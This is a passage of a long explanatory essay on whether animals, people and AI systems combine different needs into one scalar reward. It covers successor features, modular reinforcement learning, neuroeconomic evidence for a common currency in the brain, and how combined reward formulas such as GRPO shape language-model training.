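The researchers acknowledge that nineteen neurons from one animal can't establish how brains in general work. The analysis also didn't compare different levels of hunger or thirst, so it can't show whether the brain weights separate values by need. Evidence on that weighting comes from rats that had eaten their fill of either food or sucrose. Their dopamine response to a lever for the reward they had just eaten was lower from the first trial, before the lever had delivered any. The model reproduced this result, but the researchers had fitted its weights to the same data.

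### Old policies under new weights

A stored value describes what happened under the animal's past behaviour. Suppose a hungry animal always walks past a stream on its way to the meadow and never stops to drink. Its water value for that path is 0, and multiplying 0 by a greater thirst still gives 0. In one of Millidge and colleagues' simulations, an agent had to find one of three objects in a grid of 36 squares, and the researchers periodically changed which object was valuable. The agent with separate values adapted much faster than an ordinary learner, but it still needed some retraining after each change. The researchers attribute the need for retraining to imperfectly learned values, but outdated behaviour may also have contributed.

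Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with changing needs by keeping several policies. They describe each step by a list of features, φ, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these, φ · w. In their own example of hunger and thirst, the features would be food and water, and w would contain the strength of each need. For every policy, the agent learns the successor features ψ, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. The value of an action under that policy is then

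Q = ψ · w

For example, one policy might yield a total of 8 units of food and 2 of water, while a second might yield 1 unit of food and 9 of water. If the weights change to 0.4 for food and 0.6 for water, the agent can immediately calculate that the policies are worth 4.4 and 5.8.

In each situation, the agent looks up the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value, so it doesn't have to follow either policy throughout. Barreto and colleagues proved that this method is at least as good as the best stored policy, and it can be better than all of them if different policies are best in different situations. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the guaranteed value falls by 2ε / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and errors of up to 0.1, it drops from 5.8 to 3.8 in the example.

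Successor features are the general form of Millidge and colleagues' idea, because a feature can be anything the agent can predict. An older method, the successor representation, predicts visits to every place. In the 36-square grid, it stores 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, while an agent that tracks three kinds of reward stores 36 × 3 = 108. The two performed about equally well, but the smaller table can handle only combinations of rewards the agent already tracks, while the larger one can handle any new reward. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) showed that an agent with successor features can still have some performance guarantee when no weighting of its features exactly matches the new reward.

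People can also use separate values to change a trained agent's behaviour. In *Strategy Masking* (2025), particular dimensions hold the expected value of particular behaviours, and a user can hide some of these dimensions from the agent when it makes a decision.

All these calculations assume that the present weights will not change. A starving animal that expects ten meals would therefore value every meal according to its current hunger, even though the first few will fill it.

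### Need as an input

Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks with Motivation*, avoid this problem by training one network that takes the agent's needs as an input. The reward for a resource equals the agent's current need for it. Because the needs keep changing during training, the network can learn that visiting the food will make the agent less hungry.

The test used a grid with four rooms, which provided water, food, sleep and work. Each need grew by 1 at each step, up to a cap, and fell to 0 when the agent entered the matching room. The best strategy depends on the cap.

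| Strategy | Average reward with a high cap | Average reward with a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in one room | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Move back and forth between two rooms | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tour all four rooms, with three steps in each | 3.33 | 0.67 |

Shuvaev and colleagues trained 41 networks with caps from 1 to 100. The networks toured all four rooms when the cap was high and moved between two rooms when it was low. They then trained 41 more without the information about needs. Only one of these learned the tour, although it was the best strategy in three quarters of the cases. An agent can follow a fixed tour if it knows only its position, so these networks had enough information to do so. Both groups learned from a single scalar reward.

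In another task, a network had to plan the shortest route through three of ten cities, and succeeded in 82% of tests. This is weaker evidence of flexibility than it seems, because the network had almost certainly practised every set of cities in the test. It trained on 10,000 randomly chosen sets, and only 120 different sets are possible.

*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) applies a similar idea to simulated robots, whose rewards often combine several terms, such as progress and a penalty for effort. The agent acts under its usual reward but stores the terms separately. In about half of its training updates, it recalculates the same experience's reward under a different reward function, for instance by multiplying each term's weight by a number between 0.25 and 4. The network also receives information about which reward applies.

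Training with extra rewards improved performance on the usual reward by about 10% across 23 tasks. In three further tests, the researchers changed the objective without more training, for example by setting a different running speed. Agents trained with the extra rewards scored an average of 0.58 on these other objectives, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary agent, but scores fell as the objective moved further from the original one. The extra rewards didn't help a small network, and performance got worse when the network's input didn't indicate which reward applied.

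Nauman and colleagues also compared their method with one that uses successor features. After 500,000 steps on each of ten tasks, the successor-feature agent did much worse. So an agent with limited experience may do better by storing the kinds of reward separately and learning one value function that takes the weights as an input.

### When each sub-agent expects to choose

Other designs divide the agent itself into sub-agents, or modules. In some early systems, each module had one goal, and a module that gained control usually kept it until it reached that goal. In 2003, Russell and Zimdars proposed a more cooperative arrangement in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each sub-agent learns from its own reward and reports a value for every possible action to a central arbitrator, which adds the values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

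Adding the sub-agents' values works better than letting each sub-agent recommend only the action it values most. Suppose grazing on wet leaves yielded 1.2 units each of food and water. The food sub-agent would recommend foraging and the water sub-agent would recommend drinking, even though grazing has the highest total value, at 2.4 compared with 2 for each of the others.

Adding values can lead to very bad choices if each sub-agent assumes it will control the next step. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two goals, only one of which the agent can reach. Here the animal can forage, drink or wait, and the day ends once it has eaten or drunk. Each goal is worth 1, and γ is 0.9.

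| Action | Food sub-agent | Water sub-agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forage now | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drink now | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, if each sub-agent expects to choose next | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Wait, if both expect the animal to forage next | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the third row, the food sub-agent expects to forage after the wait and the water sub-agent expects to drink. Waiting has the highest total, 1.8, so the animal waits. At the next step it faces the same choice and waits again. It resembles the donkey in the old paradox that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't decide, except that the animal isn't facing a tie. Waiting scores higher than either alternative, so adding randomness to the animal's choices wouldn't solve the problem.

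Russell and Zimdars correct this by having each sub-agent learn from the action the whole agent actually takes next, using a standard method called Sarsa. The value of waiting then falls to 0.9, as in the last row, and the animal stops waiting. They showed that sub-agents trained this way arrive at the best policy overall.

Laroche and colleagues tested a similar correction in a maze game with fruit to collect and two ghosts to avoid. Uncorrected sub-agents got stuck when they looked far ahead and became unstable with noise when they looked less far ahead. The corrected ones scored well and coped with noise, even though each saw only part of the game and the guarantee no longer applied. Another way to avoid getting stuck is to discount more steeply. An agent that can move in four directions, can undo any move and never receives a negative reward won't get stuck if γ is one third or less.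 But a reward on the third step would then count for at most a ninth of its value.

If the sub-agents use the same discount factor, their corrected values add up to the value a single learner would estimate from the sum of their rewards. Dividing the agent this way can change how fast it learns, but a scalar reward can still represent its goal.

### Four learners against one

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, measured the difference in speed. Their agents moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and had to keep four internal levels near a setpoint of 5. The levels started at 0.5 and fell a little at every step. One agent was a single network whose reward was the reduction of a combined drive. The other had a separate network for each need and added the networks'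 values to choose an action. Both had about 1.1 million adjustable parameters and ran for 30,000 steps.

The single learner did better the longer it acted partly at random at the start. The modular agent did as well as the best single learners with hardly any random actions, and it reached stable levels sooner. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also leads the agent to explore in ways that help it meet the others. When the agent looks for water, its food network also learns about places that the search for food wouldn't have led it to visit.

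Halfway through another test, they fixed one of the four levels at 20. The modular agent kept the other three near their setpoints, but the single learner's levels were disturbed and didn't clearly recover. This may have more to do with the reward formulas than with modularity. The single learner's drive was the square root of the sum of the deviations raised to the fourth power. A level of 20 is 15 away from its setpoint, which adds 50,625 to that sum. If the other two levels are on target, correcting a deviation of 1 in the remaining level then earns a reward of only

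√50,626 − √50,625 ≈ 0.002

The same correction still earns a reward of 1 in the modular agent, because each network has its own drive. The test would have been fairer if the single learner had received the sum of the four separate rewards.

The single learner also reliably reached a range of setpoints in a separate test, so a scalar reward could represent the task. Both agents used a γ of 0.5 because it suited the single learner best. This value may also have helped the modular agent, in which each network learned as if it would choose the next action. In one of Laroche and colleagues' examples, with three pieces of fruit in different directions, the agent gets stuck only if γ is above 0.5.

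Some of the advantage may come from dividing the network, whatever the rewards are. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, undivided networks did worse on unfamiliar tasks than modular ones, even when they had ten times as much training. Dulberg and colleagues' follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), suggests that the benefits of modularity may explain why writers have long described people as having "multiple selves". Simulated agents can make this idea more plausible, but testing it would require evidence from people.

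### Walking with three goals

*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) fitted a modular model to how people walk. Twenty-five students wearing virtual reality headsets crossed a room with a path, 12 obstacles and 12 targets. Depending on the instructions, they had to only follow the path, or also avoid the obstacles, collect the targets, or do both.

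The model gives each object a value of r × γ^d, where r is the reward for that kind of object and d is its distance, and adds up these values to predict the direction of the next step. The researchers estimated r and γ separately for each person, task and kind of object, using three trials to predict the fourth. The following table gives the average estimates when people had all three goals. It omits the signs of the rewards, but the reward for hitting an obstacle is negative.

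| Goal | Size of reward | Size predicted from the two-goal tasks | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the path | 0.398 | 0.408 | 0.936 |
| Avoid obstacles | 0.422 | 0.415 | 0.679 |
| Collect targets | 0.180 | 0.177 | 0.768 |

The close match between the first two columns suggests that people kept roughly the same priorities when the researchers added another goal. With all three goals, the modular model's predicted direction was wrong by 28° on average, compared with 51° for a model without modules. However, each trial provided only about 100 steps of data, and the model without modules had to use approximations because there were so many possible arrangements of objects. The comparison shows that a modular model can learn more from a little data, but it doesn't show that people have separate modules in their heads.

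The discount factors matter more for whether a single reward is enough. A point on the path keeps 77% of its value at four units of distance, but an obstacle keeps only 21%. Pitis's theorem covers drives that discount at different rates, so if these estimates reflect what people want, a scalar reward would need extra information in the state.

The steep discounting may instead result from the model's assumption that the walker will head straight for each object, much like a sub-agent that expects to choose every step. Someone who sees an obstacle across the room knows there will be time to walk around it, so they might ignore it for now even if they cared as much about a future collision as about an immediate one. This would appear in the model as steep discounting.

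### Scales and weights

Adding values also requires them to be on comparable scales. As with the drive function, a change of units could alter the animal's choice. Engineers have similar trouble when they train one network on many rewards. Nauman and colleagues kept the reward normalisation from the methods they built on, because learning can become unstable when the scales differ widely.

Laroche and colleagues list voting as another way to combine advice. Voting avoids this problem because votes have no units, but it also ignores how strongly each sub-agent prefers an action. If foraging warmed the animal as well as feeding it, the sub-agents for hunger and warmth could together outvote the one for thirst, even when the animal was only slightly hungry and cold but dangerously thirsty.

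Even with comparable scales, the agent needs to know how much weight to give each need. Millidge and colleagues assume it already knows this, and suggest setting each weight in proportion to the need's distance from its setpoint. Like the drive function, this rule doesn't specify how much a shortage of food should count relative to a shortage of water.

Comparing weighted values may also leave out part of motivation. In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan (2001) points out that animals often have to decide whether a single response is worth making at all, and that this decision seems to depend on different brain processes from choosing between actions.

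Dulberg and colleagues propose that another learning agent could adjust the weights on the drives as circumstances change. That agent would need its own reward to learn the best weights, and if that reward were a single number, it would again have to measure food and water on one scale.

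## Do animals and people use a common currency?

Many biologists, psychologists and economists think that animals compare unlike benefits on a single internal scale, which they call a common currency. An animal that uses this scale for every choice is computing with a single number, so the dispute over common currencies is about the mechanism by which animals choose.

### From one body to one scale

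The usual argument has three steps:

1. An animal can do only one thing at a time.
2. It therefore has to compare activities that bring different kinds of benefit.
3. To compare them, it needs one scale.

In 1975, the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that an animal has to rank incompatible activities, because they compete for the same body, and that it needs a common currency to do so. The first claim is reasonable, since an animal can chew while it watches for hawks, but it can't walk to the meadow and to the stream at once.

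In 1986 John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, who study the evolution of behaviour, proposed that the common currency is expected reproductive success. A meal and a risk of death can both be measured by how much they change the number of descendants an animal can expect, given its present condition. In 1992 the physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed pleasure instead. An animal that is both cold and hungry would do whatever brings it the most pleasure in total.

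These proposals answer different questions. Biologists can use reproductive success to work out which choices natural selection should favour, without any animal having to calculate it, whereas pleasure is a scale that animals themselves could use when choosing. The fact that choices can be compared by their effect on reproductive success doesn't guarantee that animals can compare them by pleasure. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, suggest that evolution may have given people tastes for symmetrical faces and high-calorie drinks without the ability to trade one off against the other.

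Neuroeconomists, who combine economic theory with brain measurements, usually justify the third step by arguing from consistent choice. According to *Representations of Value in the Brain*, consistent choices mathematically require a single scale, so researchers expected to find value represented somewhere in the nervous system. The neuroscientists Shizgal and Conover wrote in 1996 that orderly choice requires the worth of all competing goods to be represented "on a single, common dimension".

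The theorems about preferences do not show that animals and people use a common currency, because they leave open how an agent chooses. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) cites the economist Milton Friedman's comparison with a skilled billiards player, who plays as if using geometry but need not know any.

### Choosing without a scale

Suppose an animal drinks whenever its water level is below 5, forages if its water is at 5 or more but its food is below 8, and otherwise rests. These rules determine its choice in every condition, even though nothing inside the animal compares food with water. An observer could still invent a score that fits these choices.

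People often seem to choose by rules that don't involve calculating what each option is worth overall. Hayden and Niv discuss one such rule, the priority heuristic, in which a person compares the options on one dimension, stops if that produces a choice, and otherwise moves on to the next dimension. This rule reproduces several well-known oddities in how people choose between gambles.

Actions can also compete directly, as in a model cited by Hamidi and Deacon in which the brain prepares several possible actions at once and these compete until one wins. A swarm of honeybees chooses a nest site in a similar way. Sites differ on roughly 20 dimensions, such as size, wind and safety from predators. As Hayden and Niv describe it, each scout checks only three or four of these, and checks them badly, before it returns to advertise the site. The sites then compete for supporters, and the swarm chooses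 one without any bee knowing what a site is worth overall.

The swarm still measures every site in one common unit, the number of bees that support it. If that counts as a currency, the third step is true but nearly trivial, since any process that ends in a single action must have some final measure of which action won. Both sides mean something stronger by a common currency. Hayden and Niv mean a value that an option has in itself, regardless of the other options available. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, requires a continuous scale that represents how good each option is, or at least how much better one is than another.

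Sripada answers such alternatives with what he calls the "How else?" argument. Without a scale, an animal would have to store its trade-offs some other way, which soon becomes unwieldy. Twenty activities, for example, form 190 pairs. If eating one food starts to make it ill, an animal with a scale can lower a single value, while one that stores a preference for each pair may have to revise 19.

This is a good reason for a brain to use a common scale, but it doesn't show that brains do. Hayden and Niv answer that calculating values is itself hard and often unnecessary. Someone choosing between an orange and a car will take the orange if they are very thirsty and the car if they need to travel. Walasek and Brown similarly argue, using the example of a sorbet and a bag of fries, that people compare things only by the standard that matters at the time, such as relief from thirst. In their view,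 no higher scale connects these standards.

The hard case is an animal that is hungry and thirsty at once. Walasek and Brown think a chooser in this position can only pick one standard or count how many standards each option wins on. Counting wins can lead in a circle, as in their example of three apartments:

| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Apartment 2 | Middle | Best | Worst |
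| Apartment 3 | Worst | Middle | Best |

A person comparing apartments two at a time might pick whichever is better on more features. If apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size, apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent, and apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size, this person will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. No fixed scale of value could produce these choices, and people do sometimes have circular preferences like this.

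Choosing by one standard requires some way to determine which standard comes first. Under one rule that Walasek and Brown discuss, people choose by whichever attribute varies most between the options. Critics of the rule replied that it fails for options of different kinds, since a difference in food can't be compared with a difference in water until both are on one scale. This objection doesn't apply to the thirsty animal with fixed thresholds, but that animal is rigid and would drink at a water level of 4.9 even if it were starving.

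### When inconsistency is no objection

Sripada argues that circular choices rule out only a common currency whose values stay fixed from one choice to the next. A brain could still use a common currency if it worked out the values anew for each choice.

Sripada illustrates this with job candidates. Candidate A has the better personality, candidate B works harder, and people like them about equally. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles A reduces how often people choose A but hardly affects B. In a model called multi-attribute decision field theory, attention moves at random between personality and work ethic, and each candidate's support adds up on a single scale, rising or falling according to how well they compare on the attribute in focus. Only B gains when attention is on work ethic, but A and the newcomer both gain when it is on personality, so they split the choices that would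 have gone to A. If A and B were each chosen half the time before, B is still chosen about half the time and A falls to about a quarter.

This is a fair defence, but if consistent choices don't prove that there is a scale and inconsistent ones don't disprove it, choices alone can't settle much. The evidence for a scale would have to come from finer measurements of behaviour or from the brain.

### Trading pain for pay

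Cabanac attempted finer measurements. In an experiment published in 1986, he paid volunteers for as long as they could bear to sit against a wall without a chair, which soon hurts the thighs. They stayed longer when the pay was higher, but each further increase in pay added less time. In other experiments, people rated how pleasant or unpleasant two sensations were, such as the temperature of a room and the strain of walking uphill. When they could then adjust one to suit the other, they tended to choose combinations whose ratings added up to the most pleasure.

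Gradual exchanges like these are evidence against a strict priority rule. If avoiding pain always came first, no rate of pay would have kept anyone against the wall. But the exchanges are consistent with direct competition, since a volunteer whose pain pushes them to stand up and whose wages push them to stay would behave the same way if the stronger push won. The ratings are also weaker evidence than they look, because the experimenter supplied the common unit by asking for both on the same kind of scale.

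Other findings suggest that the exchange rate between pain and money is unstable. Walasek and Brown cite research in which the amount people paid for pain relief depended strongly on how much money they had available. Money may well be worth less to people who have more of it, so we should expect some dependence. But Walasek and Brown find it surprising that people are so bad at pricing pain, health or safety if they really have a universal scale.

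### One region for many rewards

The best-known evidence from the brain comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity through changes in blood flow. In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) combined 13 fMRI studies in which people received or chose rewards. Some studies used only money, while others added food, drink, pain, reputation or the sight of attractive faces. For each study, they marked the point where activity related to value was strongest. These points clustered in a small area low in the front of the brain, where the ventromedial prefrontal cortex meets the orbitofrontal cortex.

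A common currency would produce this kind of overlap, but so would other arrangements. Each point in a brain scan covers many neurons, so separate groups for food and for money could lie side by side within it. Levy and Glimcher accept that overlap is not enough. If the region holds a currency, its activity should be equal whenever a person finds two different rewards equally desirable. They knew of two studies that met this condition, one comparing money with time spent looking at attractive faces and the other comparing money with food. In both, the rate at which people exchanged the two rewards matched the pattern of activity.

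Those results are the strongest evidence for a common currency in people, but all 13 studies involved money, which people learn to exchange for almost anything. People might compare prices on a common scale but not hunger and thirst.

Another worry is that the region may track a reward's salience, or how much it matters, rather than how good it is. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that more valuable rewards also attract more attention and excitement. Two earlier studies had used activity patterns for one kind of item to predict the value of, or preference for, another kind. This is better evidence than overlap, but both studies used only rewards. Punishments help to separate value from salience, because a severe punishment is highly salient but has a very low value.

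Electrical stimulation can show that a brain signal affects choices, which brain scans can't. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes experiments that causally link value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex to choices. However, the inactivation experiment in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found no effect on choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* says that studies damaging or silencing the orbitofrontal cortex have had conflicting results, and lists three other regions that also represent value and influence decisions. A common scale could be spread over several regions, but then no single region would do the whole calculation.

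### Neurons that compare

Recordings from single neurons raise a more basic problem. In a 1999 experiment that Hayden and Niv discuss, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A neuron that encoded value in a common currency should respond the same way to a reward whatever the alternative. Hayden and Niv conclude that these neurons signal the result of a comparison, which leaves open what the brain compared. Some later studies found steadier signals, but Hayden and Niv report that most findings show some dependence on the alternatives. This dependence might arise because neurons have a limited range of firing rates and readjust to the rewards on offer.

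When experimenters present two options one after the other, activity in the region during the second option tends to follow the difference in value between the two. Many neurons there show no relation to value, and some fire less as value rises.

In another experiment, monkeys chose between pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice. The researchers could tell better than chance which amount was on offer from the activity of many neurons together. Hayden and Niv object that this activity might have distinguished four familiar outcomes without placing them on a scale. They propose a stricter test: two pictures worth 0.05 millilitres each, shown together for the first time, should produce the same pattern of activity as one picture worth 0.10. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test.

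Passing that test would show a scale for juice but not yet a common currency. A common currency would require the neurons to respond equally to amounts of juice and food that the monkey liked equally. This would have to remain true after the monkey had drunk its fill and the amounts it liked equally had changed. Even then, Hayden and Niv would ask whether the neurons tracked value or just preference. Researchers can measure value only through choices, and some manipulations, such as drawing attention to an item, change people's choices without changing the item's worth.

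### One scale for learning, none for choosing

Hayden and Niv suggest that brains often learn directly what to do. In a method called actor-critic learning, one part of the agent, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect in each situation. The other part, the actor, stores only tendencies to act. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it, and if it turns out worse, less likely.

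Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses perfectly, but these numbers don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) is consistent with this. People learned which of two options was more likely to win, and separately which of two others was less likely to lose. When they later had to choose between the worse option of the winning pair and the better option of the losing pair, they tended to choose the second, although only the first could ever win. They had learned to avoid the first and favour the second, and seem to have kept those habits when the alternatives changed. A scale that readjusted to each pair would have a similar effect.

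Sripada replies that the actor still depends on a common currency while it learns, though not when the animal later chooses. The critic needs food and water in the same units to calculate whether foraging or drinking turned out better than expected.

Sripada is right about actor-critic learning but wrong to extend the claim to all reinforcement learning. In Millidge and colleagues' model, the animal learns a separate value for each kind of reward and combines these values only when it chooses. A design like this needs a common scale for choosing but not for learning.

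| How the animal chooses | Common scale in learning? | Common scale in choosing? |
|---|---|---|
| It learns one value for each action | Yes | Yes |
| It learns tendencies to act | Yes | No |
| It learns a value for each kind of reward and adds them up | No | Yes |
| It follows inborn thresholds for thirst and hunger | No | No |

Sripada also argues that people can use a common scale to choose how to make a decision. In experiments he cites, people planned ahead more carefully when the stakes were higher, but only if planning improved their results. This suggests that they weigh the benefit of thinking against the effort it takes. It doesn't show that they compare food and water on a common scale, since a person could use such a scale to pick a rule of thumb and then follow the rule without using the scale again. Sripada accepts that people who use these rules do not choose directly by overall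 value.

### Dopamine and the body's own signals

If one reward teaches the whole animal, dopamine neurons should all carry much the same prediction error. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* supports this, describing an error response that varies between neurons in only one scalar parameter. Hamidi and Deacon disagree, citing Lee and colleagues (2024), who explain differences among dopamine neurons by proposing that each calculates its error from its own set of features.

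The features in that model, however, are aspects of the animal's situation rather than kinds of benefit. One neuron might predict reward from what the animal sees and another from where it is standing, so their errors would differ even if both learned from the same single reward. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports a dopamine signal specific to visual features, which fits the model. Such findings are evidence against a single error signal, but they are compatible with a single reward.

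Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide a more direct challenge in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*. They recorded dopamine neurons in rats while changing either the number of drops in a reward or its flavour. The neurons fired more when extra drops arrived, as expected if they signal value. They also fired more when the flavour changed, although that change was meant to leave the reward's value the same. Like the nineteen monkey neurons in Millidge and colleagues' reanalysis, these neurons carry information about the kind of reward, but this does not show that the brain keeps a separate value for each kind.

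The body also produces reward signals after swallowing, which represent energy, nutrients and hydration. Yee summarises work on these signals with Weber and colleagues in *Neural and Computational Mechanisms of Motivation and Decision-making*. Hamidi and Deacon cite the same line of work, published in 2025, as evidence of several independent reward pathways. However, they place these pathways upstream of dopamine, so the signals could still merge into one. The pathways show that the body measures its needs separately, as any theory of drives assumes, but they don't show that the brain keeps the measurements separate when it learns or chooses.

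### One motivation or several?

Psychologists have a related dispute over whether motivation is a single process. Bonometti, Ruiz and colleagues (2021) describe both positions in *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience*. On one view, a separate system for every activity would be wasteful, so a single process directs behaviour towards whatever is rewarding. They picture this process as an arrow whose direction represents the target and whose length represents the strength of the motivation.

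The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson developed the other view, that motivation has three separable parts. Liking is the pleasure something gives, wanting is its pull on behaviour, and learning connects the two to past experience. Liking and wanting usually go together, but a person with an addiction can want a drug intensely without enjoying it.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Cabanac's is about the targets of motivation and Berridge and Robinson's is about its parts. Wanting could be a single process that drives the pursuit of food, water and company. But Berridge and Robinson's work undermines Cabanac's choice of pleasure as the common currency, because if people pursue things they no longer enjoy, pleasure can't determine all their choices.

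Bonometti and colleagues trained a neural network on more than three million cases of video-game play to predict how long and how intensely people would keep playing various games. It predicted intensity better than competing methods. One model can therefore cover many games, but games are a narrow range of targets, so the result provides little evidence on whether hunger and friendship share a process.

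### Feelings in place of value

Shenhav argues in *The affective gradient hypothesis* that feelings are the only kind of value behind motivated behaviour, and that no separate calculation of expected value is needed. Every situation a person thinks of comes with a feeling, which is stronger if the situation seems close or likely. Someone writing a grant application may at the same time dread missing the deadline, feel hungry and be curious about a new email. Each possible action makes some of these situations more likely and others less so, and the person moves towards better feelings and away from worse ones.

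Cabanac would have added these feelings together. Shenhav thinks the brain might do this but doesn't have to, because each feeling could influence actions directly and in parallel with the others. If feelings work this way, people should find it hard to judge how much better an option is than its best alternative, since they would have no feeling for the difference between sushi and tacos.

The difficulty comes when hunger pulls the writer toward the kitchen while dread keeps them at the desk. Shenhav describes the process as optimising several objectives at once, but something has to combine them before an action can be selected. If the feelings act on the same muscles and the stronger one wins, that competition selects the action, but it provides only a thin common measure like the one the bees have.

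Yee suggests more broadly that people and animals may be trying to reach a desired internal state, such as bodily balance, low effort or a good mood, rather than maximizing external reward. This would change what they value, but they could still use a single scale of value, because a drive function combines several needs into one number.

### How much of the mechanism is settled

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hayden and Niv accept that brains may calculate values when they need to, but deny that they do so by default. Sripada argues that the common currency applies widely, but allows important exceptions. The evidence for a common currency is strongest for people comparing money with something else, and much weaker for animals choosing between food and water.

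The most informative experiments would use choices that are hard to fit on a single scale. David Spurrett, a philosopher who discussed Levy and Glimcher's paper in 2014, suggested two kinds. If some people would not give up any amount of one good for any amount of another, their choices and brain activity should both show a break in the scale. If some goods cannot be compared at all, that should also be detectable in both. Spurrett knew of no serious attempt to test the second idea with neuroeconomic methods.

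Even if we knew whether the brain uses a common currency, we still wouldn't know whether a scalar can describe an agent's preferences. An observer can perfectly describe the choices of the animal with fixed thresholds using a single scale, even though the animal has no such scale inside it. The people choosing between job candidates may well add up support on a single scale, but no fixed set of values describes their preferences, because those preferences shift with the list of candidates.

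## What happens when AI systems are trained on combined rewards?

Developers specify the common currency in a language model's training, so no one has to infer it from brain scans. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers want answers to be correct, readable, short, helpful and safe, so they score several of these qualities and usually combine the scores into one number.

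### The formulas developers use

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the reward formulas DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model. An early version received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for placing its reasoning between the required markers. This version tended to mix languages, so DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, even though that reward slightly lowered performance. Separate models scored helpfulness and safety, but each general prompt belonged to only one of those two categories, so no answer earned both rewards. The balance between helpfulness and safety therefore depended partly on how many prompts of each kind the training included.

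*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives agents that use software tools up to 3 points for alignment, which includes avoiding unsafe steps, and up to 2 for correct format. It then subtracts points for any turn longer than 400 tokens (words or pieces of words). A turn of 800 tokens loses 1 point, a third of the range for alignment. The formula therefore implies an exchange rate between safety and brevity.

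Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for helpfulness that combines a judge model's score with a penalty for length. The judge compares each answer with a reference answer on nine attributes, including safety, correctness, coverage, focus and tone. It then picks one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, and that level is converted to a score between 0 and 1. The company subtracts the length penalty because the judge scored long answers too highly.

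Human ratings gave some support for using one score. A single "quality" factor accounted for most of the variation in the nine attributes and had a correlation of 0.95 with people's overall preferences. But the weights people gave the attributes changed as the model improved. Coverage counted most when they rated early, weak versions, and focus counted for more later. Raters cared less about something the model already supplied, much as an animal wants water less after drinking enough. Reflection AI collected new ratings every two weeks to keep up with these changes.

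Some of its other rewards are single numbers but not weighted sums. On prompts with about 22 requirements each, the model earned 1 if it met all of them and 0 otherwise. This led to more answers that met every requirement than averaging did. For factual questions, the model earned 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for admitting it didn't know and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing was worthwhile only if it had more than a 50% chance of being right.

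The company also trained one teacher model for reasoning and agent tasks and another for conversation and safety. A final model then learned to imitate the teacher best suited to each kind of task. This avoids putting every reward into one formula, but someone still has to decide which teacher handles which task.

### Answers with the same total

Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and each answer can earn one point for correctness, one for format and one for staying within a length limit. A popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), adds up each answer's points, subtracts the average total for the four answers and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals vary. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

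| Answer | Correct | Format | Length | Total | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Answer A is correct but too long, while answer B is short and properly formatted but wrong. Training encourages both equally because their rewards add up to the same total. Doubling the weight on correctness makes training favor A over B, but B then ties with an answer that is correct but has neither the right format nor the right length. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that in GRPO, once the rewards have been added, the training signal depends only on the totals.

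A tie isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who gives correctness and brevity equal weight has chosen to count a point of one as much as a point of the other. But few developers think a short wrong answer is as good as a long right one.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a further loss of information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers and two rewards. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns 1 point, the signals are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer earns both points, the signals are the same, so training encourages meeting two goals no more strongly than meeting one.

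The reward that varies most can also dominate the training signal. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when the rewards are unrelated, each one's correlation with the training signal equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two equally weighted rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the second almost completely determines the training signal.

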